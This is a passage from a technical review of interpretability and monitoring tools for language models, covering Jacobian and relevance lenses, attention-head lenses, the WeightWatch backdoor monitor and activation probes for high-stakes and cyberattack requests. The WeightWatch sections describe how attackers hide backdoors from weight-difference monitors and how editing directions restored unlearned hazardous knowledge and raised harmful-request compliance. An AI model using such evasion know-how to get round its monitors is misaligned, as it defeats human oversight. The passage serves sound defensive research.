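Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask what an average of derivatives approximates. Let $f(h)$ be the average final vector at the current and later positions, given the activation $h$. The straight-line map that best predicts $f(h)$ from $h$, in the least-squares sense, has the slope

$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

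If $h$ is normally distributed and $f$ is smooth enough, the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ by Stein's lemma. The J-lens would then be the best linear prediction of what the model is about to represent.

A one-dimensional example shows why the condition matters. Let $f(h) = h^3$, whose derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is always either −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1. The average derivative and the best-fitting slope can differ more the further the activations are from a normal distribution.

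This casts some doubt on Nanda's explanation. If activations were normally distributed, derivatives and regression would give the same matrix, so using derivatives couldn't by itself stop a lens from skipping ahead. Any advantage the Jacobian lens has over the tuned lens would then have to come from its different target, since the tuned lens is fitted only to the output at the current position. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so using derivatives may matter too. Neither work separates the two explanations.

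Yan and colleagues measured two sources of error at each layer of Qwen3-8B: curvature that no linear map can capture, and departure from a normal distribution. Both grew with distance from the output, and they offer this as the reason the J-lens fails in early layers. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because they count any departure from the best linear prediction as an error, and results from the tuned lens suggest that the best prediction of the output is often a poor guide to the steps before it.

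They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives in the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbours, and mostly concern the next token. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or depend on many earlier ones.

This suggested a simple repair, keeping only the largest pairs. To test it, they counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept reached the top ten. The average count over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they kept the top 20% of pairs, but fell to 16.5 when they kept only 1%. The best version did no better on two-step questions, and the largest gain was on the foreign-language prompts. The count also rises when the same concept appears in more places, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean the lens finds more concepts. The work covers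 one model and is still in progress.

### Cleaner readings from early layers

If early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, no repair to the lens will help. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether early layers contain anything of this kind. The post *R-lens* (2026) gives good evidence that the lens is at least part of the problem, because changing the backward pass makes many early readings meaningful.

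A derivative describes a tiny change, but the lens multiplies the Jacobian by the whole activation. This causes trouble wherever the model's calculation is not a straight line. The R-lens borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the total:

- *Normalisation.* Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the ordinary derivative along the vector itself is zero. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, which keeps the vector's contribution.
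- *Activation functions.* Many MLP blocks multiply a number $z$ by a factor that itself depends on $z$. The R-lens treats the factor as fixed.
- *Products.* MLP blocks also multiply pairs of numbers. For 3 × 4 = 12, the ordinary derivatives are 4 and 3, and multiplying each by its own input gives 12 + 12 = 24, which counts the product twice. The R-lens halves each share.

The model's forward calculation and its attention heads stay as they are, so fitting costs about the same as for the J-lens.

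On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gives "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens does so only from layer 14. At "Jordan" in the basketball sentence, the R-lens gives "basketball" at layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the J-lens. The R-lens also gives far fewer meaningless fragments, such as "zinho" and "euw", in early layers. Removing R-lens directions for intermediate concepts usually reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing J-lens directions did, which suggests that the model uses these concepts.

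The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested. The benefit grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The R-lens mainly helps by finding concepts in earlier layers, since the J-lens finds most of them later. One exception is at "Verona", where the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens puts it below rank 1,000. This advantage matters more for tracking a calculation from layer to layer than for checking whether a concept is present.

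The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has matched pairs of lenses for several open models, so anyone can make this comparison without fitting a lens. Both lenses in a pair were fitted on the same 25 prompts, so any difference between their readings comes from the backward pass.

The J++ lens of October 2026 combines this change with the clustering described earlier. Ayonrinde and Lindsey began by observing that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which an equal average does not filter out. Yan and colleagues diagnosed the problem differently and keep the largest derivatives. The J++ lens keeps the clusters that produce good readings, whatever their size, which seems safer because the largest entries on GPT-2 produced only filler.

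It also removes tokens that turn up in readings for no apparent reason. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they present this as an early result. An auditor should check the list of removed tokens, since those tokens can't appear in a reading even when they matter.

### Concepts that take several tokens

None of these corrections can give a concept's name if the name takes more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues tried a template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that end just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages and calculated the direction that best separates them from the activations for other words. This lens gave "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full, and it worked about equally well for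 words of one to four tokens. But someone has to choose the words beforehand, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

The Concept Lens, which Gong and colleagues published in August 2026, removes the need for a fixed list. (A lens built from attention heads has the same name but works differently.) It starts from the fragments that the J-lens or R-lens provides:

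1. Take highly ranked tokens as possible first tokens of a phrase. Show the model the original prompt with each one and let it complete the phrase, so that "black" may become "black hole".
2. Put each phrase in a short prompt that tells the model to remember it, followed by a neutral sentence about the capital of France. Average the activations over that sentence and subtract what the sentence produces with any phrase. The remainder represents the concept.
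3. Pass this vector and the original activation through the lens and compare their directions. Rank the phrases together with ordinary tokens.

Gong and colleagues tested this on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept without naming it. The right phrase reached the top ten at some layer in the chosen range on 36.6% of prompts when they started from the J-lens, 54.5% when they started from the R-lens, and 21.7% when they used the template lens.

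Most failures came from the first step, where the right phrase was not proposed as a candidate. When the researchers added that phrase themselves, it reached the top ten on 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the setup.

The opposite error is also possible. The first step uses the prompt as well as the activation, so a phrase may become a candidate because it suits the text, although its score in the third step doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose it. Comparing closely matched prompts helps. In one example, the model answered that Noor was the youngest both for a puzzle with contradictory statements and for a consistent version of it. The Concept Lens gave "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

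## Building a lens from attention heads or from weight changes

The Jacobian lens averages the effects of everything that later layers do to an activation. A head lens uses only attention heads chosen because they copy the kind of information the lens should show. Its matrix comes from those heads' weights, so it needs no derivatives. WeightWatch, a related method, takes its directions from the changes that further training makes to an existing model's weights.

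### What an attention head carries

An attention head's query and key weights determine which positions in the text it attends to, and its value and output weights determine what it takes from them. The value matrix $V$ compresses an activation of $d$ numbers into a much shorter list of $m$ numbers, and the output matrix $O$ expands that list back to $d$ numbers. If the head puts all its attention on a position with activation $h$, it adds $OVh$ to the residual stream at the current position, leaving normalisation aside.

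The product $OV$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of rank at most $m$, so its output can vary in at most $m$ independent directions. In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096 and $m$ is 128, so a single head discards most of an activation.

Suppose $d = 3$ and $m = 1$, with $V = (1, 0, 1)$ and $O = (0, 2, 0)^\top$. For the activation (2, 5, 1), the value step gives 2 + 1 = 3, and the output step gives (0, 6, 0). The head adds the first and third numbers, doubles the sum and puts it in the second entry at another position. The 5 has no effect on the output because the second entry of $V$ is 0.

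An attention head's $OV$ weights are the same for every text, so we can apply them to an activation the head never attended to and see what the head would have copied.

### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy tokens

Induction heads let a model repeat earlier text. When a token appears a second time, a *token induction head* attends to the token that followed it the first time and copies that token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type, the *concept induction head*, which copies the meaning of a whole word.

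Their test relies on words that take several tokens, such as "cardinals", which Llama-2-7b splits into "card" and "inals". A head that copies one token at a time should make only "card" more likely. A head that carries the whole word should also make "inals" more likely one step later. To score a head, they did the following:

1. Write some random tokens followed by a name that takes several tokens. Repeat the random tokens and add the first token of the name, so that the model can finish the name by copying.
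2. Make a second prompt with different random tokens in the first half, which leaves nothing to copy.
3. Take the head's output at the last repeated random token in the first prompt and insert it at the same position in the second.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the name's second token at the next position, and average the result over 1,024 names.

To score token induction heads, they replaced the names with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. They scored every head in four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The top concept heads and top token heads overlapped little and attended to different places. In "windowpane", the token heads attended to "window", the next token to copy, while the concept heads attended to "ane", the end of the word.

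Removing the heads gives better evidence of what they do. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top concept heads with average values, Llama-2-7b became much worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Removing the token heads had the opposite effect. With 32 of them removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly, writing "many times" for "in many cases".

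The meanings also seem to be independent of language. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often translated the Spanish word into Chinese instead. In the talk *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (2026), Feucht reported a success rate of almost 40%, close to the model's normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese.

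Concept heads and token heads are less distinct in some models. Removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b also damaged translation, perhaps because that model had much less training than the others. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads damaged nonsense copying.

The effects of single heads are also tiny. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, and the next head raised it by about a tenth as much. The order of the lower-ranked heads therefore depends on very small differences, some of which may be noise. The top head also ranks first for carrying information about which task the model should perform, so a lens that includes it may pick up more than word meaning.

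### Adding the heads together

A *concept lens* is the sum of the value-output matrices of the $k$ highest-scoring concept heads, here called $C_k$:

$$L_{C_k} = \sum_{(\ell,i)\in C_k} O_{\ell,i}V_{\ell,i}$$

The index $(\ell,i)$ means head $i$ in layer $\ell$. Using the top token heads instead gives a *token lens*. To read an activation as words, one multiplies it by the matrix and decodes the result with the logit lens.

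If the chosen heads were all in one layer, $L_{C_k}h$ would be what they add to the residual stream when they attend only to that position. But they come from several layers, so the lens applies one layer's weights to another layer's activations. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, justify this by its success in earlier work, and suggest that representations in the middle layers may be interchangeable. This assumption seems less safe for layers that are far apart, given the drift that Belrose and colleagues measured. The decoding step also shares the logit lens's weakness of ignoring later layers.

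The best-known example uses the token "inals" in three prompts about different kinds of cardinals. According to Feucht and colleagues, the concept lens gives words about sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. The token lens shows how a word is written. Feucht (2025) points out that it recovers the current token, while the logit lens shows predictions of the next one. A head lens is therefore a reasonable way to find out how a model has understood an ambiguous word, but there is no particular reason to expect it to show what the model is about to do.

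### The vector-arithmetic test

In November 2025, Feucht, Wallace and Bau tested whether the concept lens separates meaning from everything else, since a few good readings of "cardinals" don't show that it does. They used an old idea from research on word vectors. If a model represents the relation between a capital and its country consistently, then Athens − Greece + China should give Beijing.

They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and recorded Llama-2-7b's activation at the word's last token. They then did the arithmetic with these activations and checked whether the word in the task nearest to the result was the right one. They repeated this with each activation multiplied by the concept lens, by the token lens, or by the sum of all the heads' matrices.

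A small example shows why a lens might help. Suppose the first number in each vector identifies a country, the second is 1 for a capital, and the third concerns spelling:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Greece | (1, 0, 3) |
| Athens | (1, 1, 1) |
| China | (4, 0, 2) |
| Beijing | (4, 1, 5) |

Athens − Greece + China is (4, 1, 0), which is closer to China than to Beijing because the spelling numbers don't follow the pattern. A lens that drops the third number gives (4, 1), which matches Beijing exactly.

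On capital cities, the concept lens was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw activations. The lens was as accurate as asking the model for the answer after showing it five examples. The token lens did best on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, where Feucht and colleagues report accuracy of around 80%, compared with around 30% for raw activations. Either lens worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked for plural verbs, which makes sense because a plural verb usually means the same as a singular one.

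Choosing particular heads didn't always help. For turning adjectives into adverbs, comparatives or superlatives, the chosen heads did no better than all the heads added together. The method also failed on many tasks from a second collection, including matching national parks to their locations. Some of these failures are unavoidable. For opposites, the same difference can't lead both from "possible" to "impossible" and back again. When the method failed on the spelling tasks, the nearest word was often one of the words already in the sum.

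The result also doesn't depend on a narrow "meaning subspace", though the researchers first expected it would. Eighty heads with up to 128 directions each are enough to fill a 4,096-dimensional space, and the summed matrix does have full rank. But accuracy stayed about the same when they kept only the matrix's 256 strongest directions. The lens seems to work by making some directions much stronger than others, without removing the rest entirely.

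This is good evidence that the concept lens brings out word meaning. It is weaker evidence that the lens can read concepts from activations, because the test compared vectors and never used the words that the lens produces. The right answer also only had to rank above the other words in the same task.

### Limits for safety work

Choosing the heads for a lens requires example texts and a causal test on every head. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) describes a number, computed without data, that is low for heads whose attention depends little on token position. Across four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, its correlation with how strongly a head performs induction ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were always in the lowest 7% to 30%. The number could therefore reduce how many heads need testing,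 but many other heads also have low values. These results are also for ordinary induction, so finding concept heads would still require the causal test.

The number of heads is also a free choice. Feucht and colleagues use 80 of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads because inserting concepts into translations worked best with about that many. That number may not suit another model, and trying several values carries the same risk as trying several layers.

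The published evidence comes from tests on the meanings of single words and names, in open models that are small by current standards. No one appears to have published a test of a head lens on a safety concept such as deception or dangerous intent. The nearest work on heads is *From Concepts to Components* (2025), which selects heads whose outputs resemble a direction for safety and then strengthens or weakens them. Strengthening them made a model repeat the word "safety", but this method changes the model's behaviour and does not read its activations. *DANGERLENS* (2026) looks for hazardous concepts behind safe replies, but it uses a Jacobian lens.

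The scoring test finds heads that copy names from earlier text. If a model forms an intention that appears nowhere in its prompt, those heads may be unrelated to it. An auditor could use a test closer to the concept of interest to choose heads, but would then need examples of that concept, which removes much of the lens's advantage over a probe.

### WeightWatch: directions from what training changed

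Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a particular purpose. It can also install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger phrase switches on. If the original model is public, an auditor can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and look at the difference.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned this into a monitor called WeightWatch, published in August 2025. It uses two matrices from each layer, the output matrix of the attention heads and the last matrix of the MLP block, because these add information to the residual stream. For each one, they calculate

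$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

This is a singular value decomposition, which breaks the change into separate parts ordered by size. Part $i$ measures how far the input extends along $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$ and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. For example, suppose fine-tuning changed a two-by-two matrix by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

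The fine-tuned model adds three times the first input number to the second output number. The weight change has a single part, with $\sigma = 3$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$. An activation that points unusually strongly along $u$ may therefore come from the behaviour that fine-tuning added.

The monitor then works as follows:

1. Keep the 20 directions $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each matrix, which makes 40 per layer.
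2. Run the model on ordinary conversations. Calculate the cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors) between each token's activation and each direction.
3. Record the lowest and highest value for every direction.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside any of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

After a triggered prompt widens the range in the last step, a second prompt with the same trigger may go unnoticed. An operator therefore has to act on the first alarm or stop updating the ranges.

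The false-positive rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary text. After $n$ similar samples, the next one has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 samples. The bound assumes that the kind of traffic doesn't change.

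### Detection rates

Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the monitor on two large collections of chats, WildChat and UltraChat. For the models trained to forget a topic, they used only UltraChat, with the forgotten content filtered out. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

| What fine-tuning did | Flagged from the prompt alone | Flagged by the end of the reply | Ordinary chats flagged |
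|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, small low-rank update, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, small low-rank update, multiple triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.79% |
| Forgetting hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 34% | 36% | 0.74% |
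| Suppressing harmful content | 89% | 95% | 0.90% |

The false positive rate on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was below 1% in every case. The poor result for one backdoor probably comes from its trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Ordinary chats also contain these words, so calibration had already widened the ranges. The researchers got a much better result with different words, but an attacker could choose common ones.

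On five models with backdoors from poisoned feedback, WeightWatch caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate below 2%. A simpler method, measuring the size of the difference between the two models' activations, did nearly as well on two of the five but caught only 12% to 52% on the other three. BEAT, which needs no access to weights, caught at most 32% at the same false-positive rate. BEAT did much better in its original tests, which measured false positives on 100 short prompts. The WeightWatch tests used a more varied mix of prompts, including attempts to bypass safety training.

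WeightWatch can also distinguish prompts that contain a trigger from prompts that are merely harmful. In one poisoned model, a direction taken from the weight difference cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Directions made by comparing pairs of sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not reliably identify the trigger.

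### What WeightWatch needs and where it fails

WeightWatch requires the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition directly to the fine-tuned weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Many companies release only a finished model, so an outside auditor may have no base weights to subtract.

The method is also better at monitoring than at finding a backdoor before release, because a monitor only has to react when someone uses the trigger, while an auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs it to appear somewhere in the test conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan tried open-ended auditing by running a million conversations through three public models and having another model describe those with the most extreme values. They found that Qwen 2.5 7B uses emojis unusually often, which a separate test confirmed. But the directions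 don't reliably show what was in the training data. Politics made up about 2% to 4% of the data used to fine-tune OLMo, yet none of the descriptions of its directions mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change how a model behaves.

Some of the weight change from fine-tuning is unrelated to what was distinctive about that fine-tuning. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored each token in the vocabulary by how strongly a weight change acts on it. The rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in several harmless fine-tunes. After this correction, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token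 was "ledger". Unlike WeightWatch, this method identifies part of the trigger without running the suspect model, but it needs about five clean fine-tunes as well as the base model.

An attacker who knows about these methods can avoid them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, decoded WeightWatch's directions into words and found two ways to hide a backdoor. One is to train only the matrices that take information from the residual stream. The matrices that WeightWatch compares then don't change, so it has no directions to monitor. The other is to reorder the hidden units inside the MLP blocks. This leaves the model's behaviour the same, but subtracting one model's weights from the other's then compares unrelated units. Methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs still found these backdoors. Khilar's method failed when the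 attacker added its score to the training objective as a penalty, and the backdoor still worked every time.

A direction from a weight difference may also reflect a behaviour without causing it. Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Finding a trigger in the weights also doesn't prove that the trigger has any effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a harmless model trained on the same prompts learned to recognise the trigger just as strongly. An auditor who finds a candidate phrase should run the model with and without it.

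Intervening on WeightWatch's directions can change a model's behaviour, which creates a risk of misuse. By removing or strengthening selected directions, Zhong and Raghunathan recovered 77% of a model's original performance on hazardous biology questions that its developers had trained it to forget. Combined with a short addition to the prompt, the same technique raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82% on a model specifically trained to resist them. Anyone with the weights of a base model and its safety-trained version can do this, so publishing both helps attackers as well as auditors.

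## Training a probe

Unlike a lens, a probe uses a direction fitted to labelled examples of one chosen concept. The fitting is quick and well understood, and most problems come from the examples.

### Defining the concept and collecting examples

A concept's definition has to be clear enough for people or models to label examples consistently. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as those involving medical or investment advice. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, then discarded examples rated 4 to 7 and those with uncertain ratings. This made the labels cleaner, but they filtered their test data in the same way, so the tests contain few of the borderline cases that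 a deployed monitor would encounter. As they acknowledge, the probe may also have learned GPT-4o's particular interpretation of high stakes.

A probe's training labels can also mark a different concept from the one it is named after. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares published probes and finds that many so-called deception probes effectively learned from examples of lying. A model can deceive someone with true statements, and there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained only on lies to detect that.

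Real examples of dangerous behaviour are scarce, so most training sets are synthetic. McKenzie and colleagues first simply asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages, but the results relied too much on particular words. They then had the model write pairs of situations with the same subject and type of user but different stakes, and turn each situation into messages of varying length, tone, language and style. Finally, they used a word-counting classifier to remove examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" and "trivial", which left about 8,000 examples.

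Some concepts need far fewer training examples than others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. On the main model tested, high-stakes probes did not improve noticeably beyond 110 to 170 examples, while probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed at least 350.

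The difference came mainly from how varied the concept is. Whatever the concept, about 7 to 11 synthetic examples of one kind of conversation typically gave half of the possible improvement on that kind. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation also recognised the other kinds, with a typical AUROC of 0.98. For instruction-following, the typical AUROC on other kinds was 0.80 for synthetic conversations and only 0.59 for real ones. For example, a probe trained on unjustified refusals may not recognise a reply that contradicts a document the user supplied. Someone building such a probe should list the ways a reply can fail and collect examples of each. Training on one kind and testing on the rest shows how much this variety matters for a given concept, and it needs no data from deployment.

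Sometimes only a handful of real positive examples exist. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty with 1 to 10 positives. Using hundreds or thousands of negatives, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 or more positives, the benefit almost disappeared.

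They also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the positive examples with this generated spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to detect the language model's style. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so these results are little help in estimating how many examples a probe for a new kind of misbehaviour would need.

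### Storing activations and choosing a layer

The next step is to run the model on every example and save its activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) recommends keeping them on disk if the probe reads a single layer, because this makes trying different designs much faster. Storage grows with the number of layers, so this is less practical for multi-layer probes such as those in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++.

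Researchers usually train probes on activations from a middle layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating with a different part held out each time. The data for the final test should not be used to choose the layer.

Related examples also need to stay together when the data is split. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) held out whole groups of prompts that shared the same alarming words, and chose the layer using only the remaining groups. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the best layer ranged from 27 to 45 depending on which group was left out. A few hundred examples may not be enough to identify a single best layer.

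### Fitting the direction

A logistic probe converts an activation $h$ into a probability that the concept is present:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The direction $w$ and the offset $b$ are what training has to find. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss over $n$ examples, where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p(h_i))\right]$$

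Mistakes add the most to the sum when the probe gives the correct label a probability near zero. A positive example adds 0.1 if the probe gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive, but 4.6 if that probability is 0.01.

An activation usually has thousands of entries, while the training set may have only a few hundred examples. In that case, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on the training examples is no evidence that the probe has found the concept. Control tasks, which train probes on arbitrary labels, address this problem. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in the data.

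A mean-difference probe needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average negative activation, $\mu_-$, from the average positive one, $\mu_+$:

$$\theta = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \theta \cdot h$$

A simple threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for positives and (1, 1) for negatives. The direction is the difference between them, (2, 0). The halfway point is (2, 1), so the threshold is 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4. The activation (2.6, 5) scores 2 × 2.6 + 0 × 5 = 5.2, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it.

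The second number, 5, doesn't affect this score because the class means don't differ there. But suppose that within each class, the two numbers vary by the same amount and tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5. The high second number then helps explain why the first is also high. A corrected version of the probe, which Tyagi and Heimersheim also describe, accounts for this by using the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Here that direction is (2, −1), up to a constant factor. The activation now scores 0.2, below the new threshold of 3, so the probe doesn't flag it. The correction is harder to apply to real activations because $\Sigma$ then has millions of entries to estimate.

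All of these probes add up separate contributions from each entry of the activation, so they can't express that two features matter only in combination. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) add products of entries to a linear probe. They train the linear part first and keep it fixed while training the products, so a monitor can stop at the linear score when the answer is clear and calculate the products only for uncertain prompts. The products improved accuracy by up to 10% for certain categories of harmful prompt on some models.

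### Pooling token scores

A probe can score every token, but a monitor needs one score for the whole exchange. If $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ is the score of token $t$ and the text has $n$ tokens, the main options are:

| Pooling method | Score for the exchange |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Last token | $s_n$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest average of $s_t$ over any $k$ consecutive tokens |
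| Softmax | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with weights $a_t$ proportional to $e^{s_t/\phi}$ |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with weights $a_t$ proportional to $e^{q \cdot h_t}$ |

The softmax weights and the attention weights each add up to 1. The softmax method gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, and the constant $\phi$ controls how much more. The attention method learns a second direction, $q$, that sets the token weights.

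The best way to combine a probe's token scores depends on how much of the text contains the evidence. Suppose a harmful request takes up 10 consecutive tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the mean is 2, so the probe detects the request. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is −0.94, so the probe misses it. The maximum rolling mean over 10 tokens is 5 in both cases. But using a maximum also makes false positives more likely in longer texts, because they contain more harmless passages that could happen to score high.

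### High-stakes probes on real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested these methods on six datasets that differed from their synthetic training examples, including medical records, chatbot conversations and requests to use software tools. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, while using only the last token consistently did badly. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

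The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916, similar to that of classifiers made from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, though the largest language models did better. The probe needed about a millionth of the computation, assuming the monitored model had already produced the activations.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, where a false alarm leads to a further check instead of blocking a user.

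Adding just 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation being monitored improved the probe noticeably, and the synthetic examples remained useful even with 256 real ones. These results matter because the probes performed unevenly on new data. On a mental-health dataset not used in development, they did worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers, and the researchers don't know why.

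### Probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. Detection is difficult because an attacker's request can look much like legitimate security work, or even ordinary programming.

The training data was almost entirely short prompts, with attacks of under 10,000 tokens. Users can also paste in whole codebases, so the researchers built test prompts of up to about a million tokens by placing a short request before, after or among large amounts of code. They also tested conversations that gradually became malicious, known methods for bypassing safety training, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

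Each probe's threshold was the value that minimised a weighted average of its error rates on separate validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts counted 10 times as much as missed attacks and 25 times as much as false alarms on harmless security questions. The last column of the table gives the same weighted average for the test data.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
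|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
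| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |

The mean and attention probes detected most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, which would happen if the rest of the text diluted the signal. Two other designs, the moving-average probe and MultiMax, corrected this but flagged too many harmless prompts. The moving-average probe takes the highest value of a running average that favours recent tokens. MultiMax scores each token along several directions and adds up the highest score from each direction.

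The researchers chose a compromise design that slides a 10-token window along the text, calculates an attention-weighted average within each window, and takes the highest average. Before scoring, a small neural network transforms each token's activation, as in the other attention and MultiMax probes.

Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best, tried about 2,500 designs and found some similar to MultiMax. It used some long prompts to compare designs, so its result doesn't come purely from generalising from short text.

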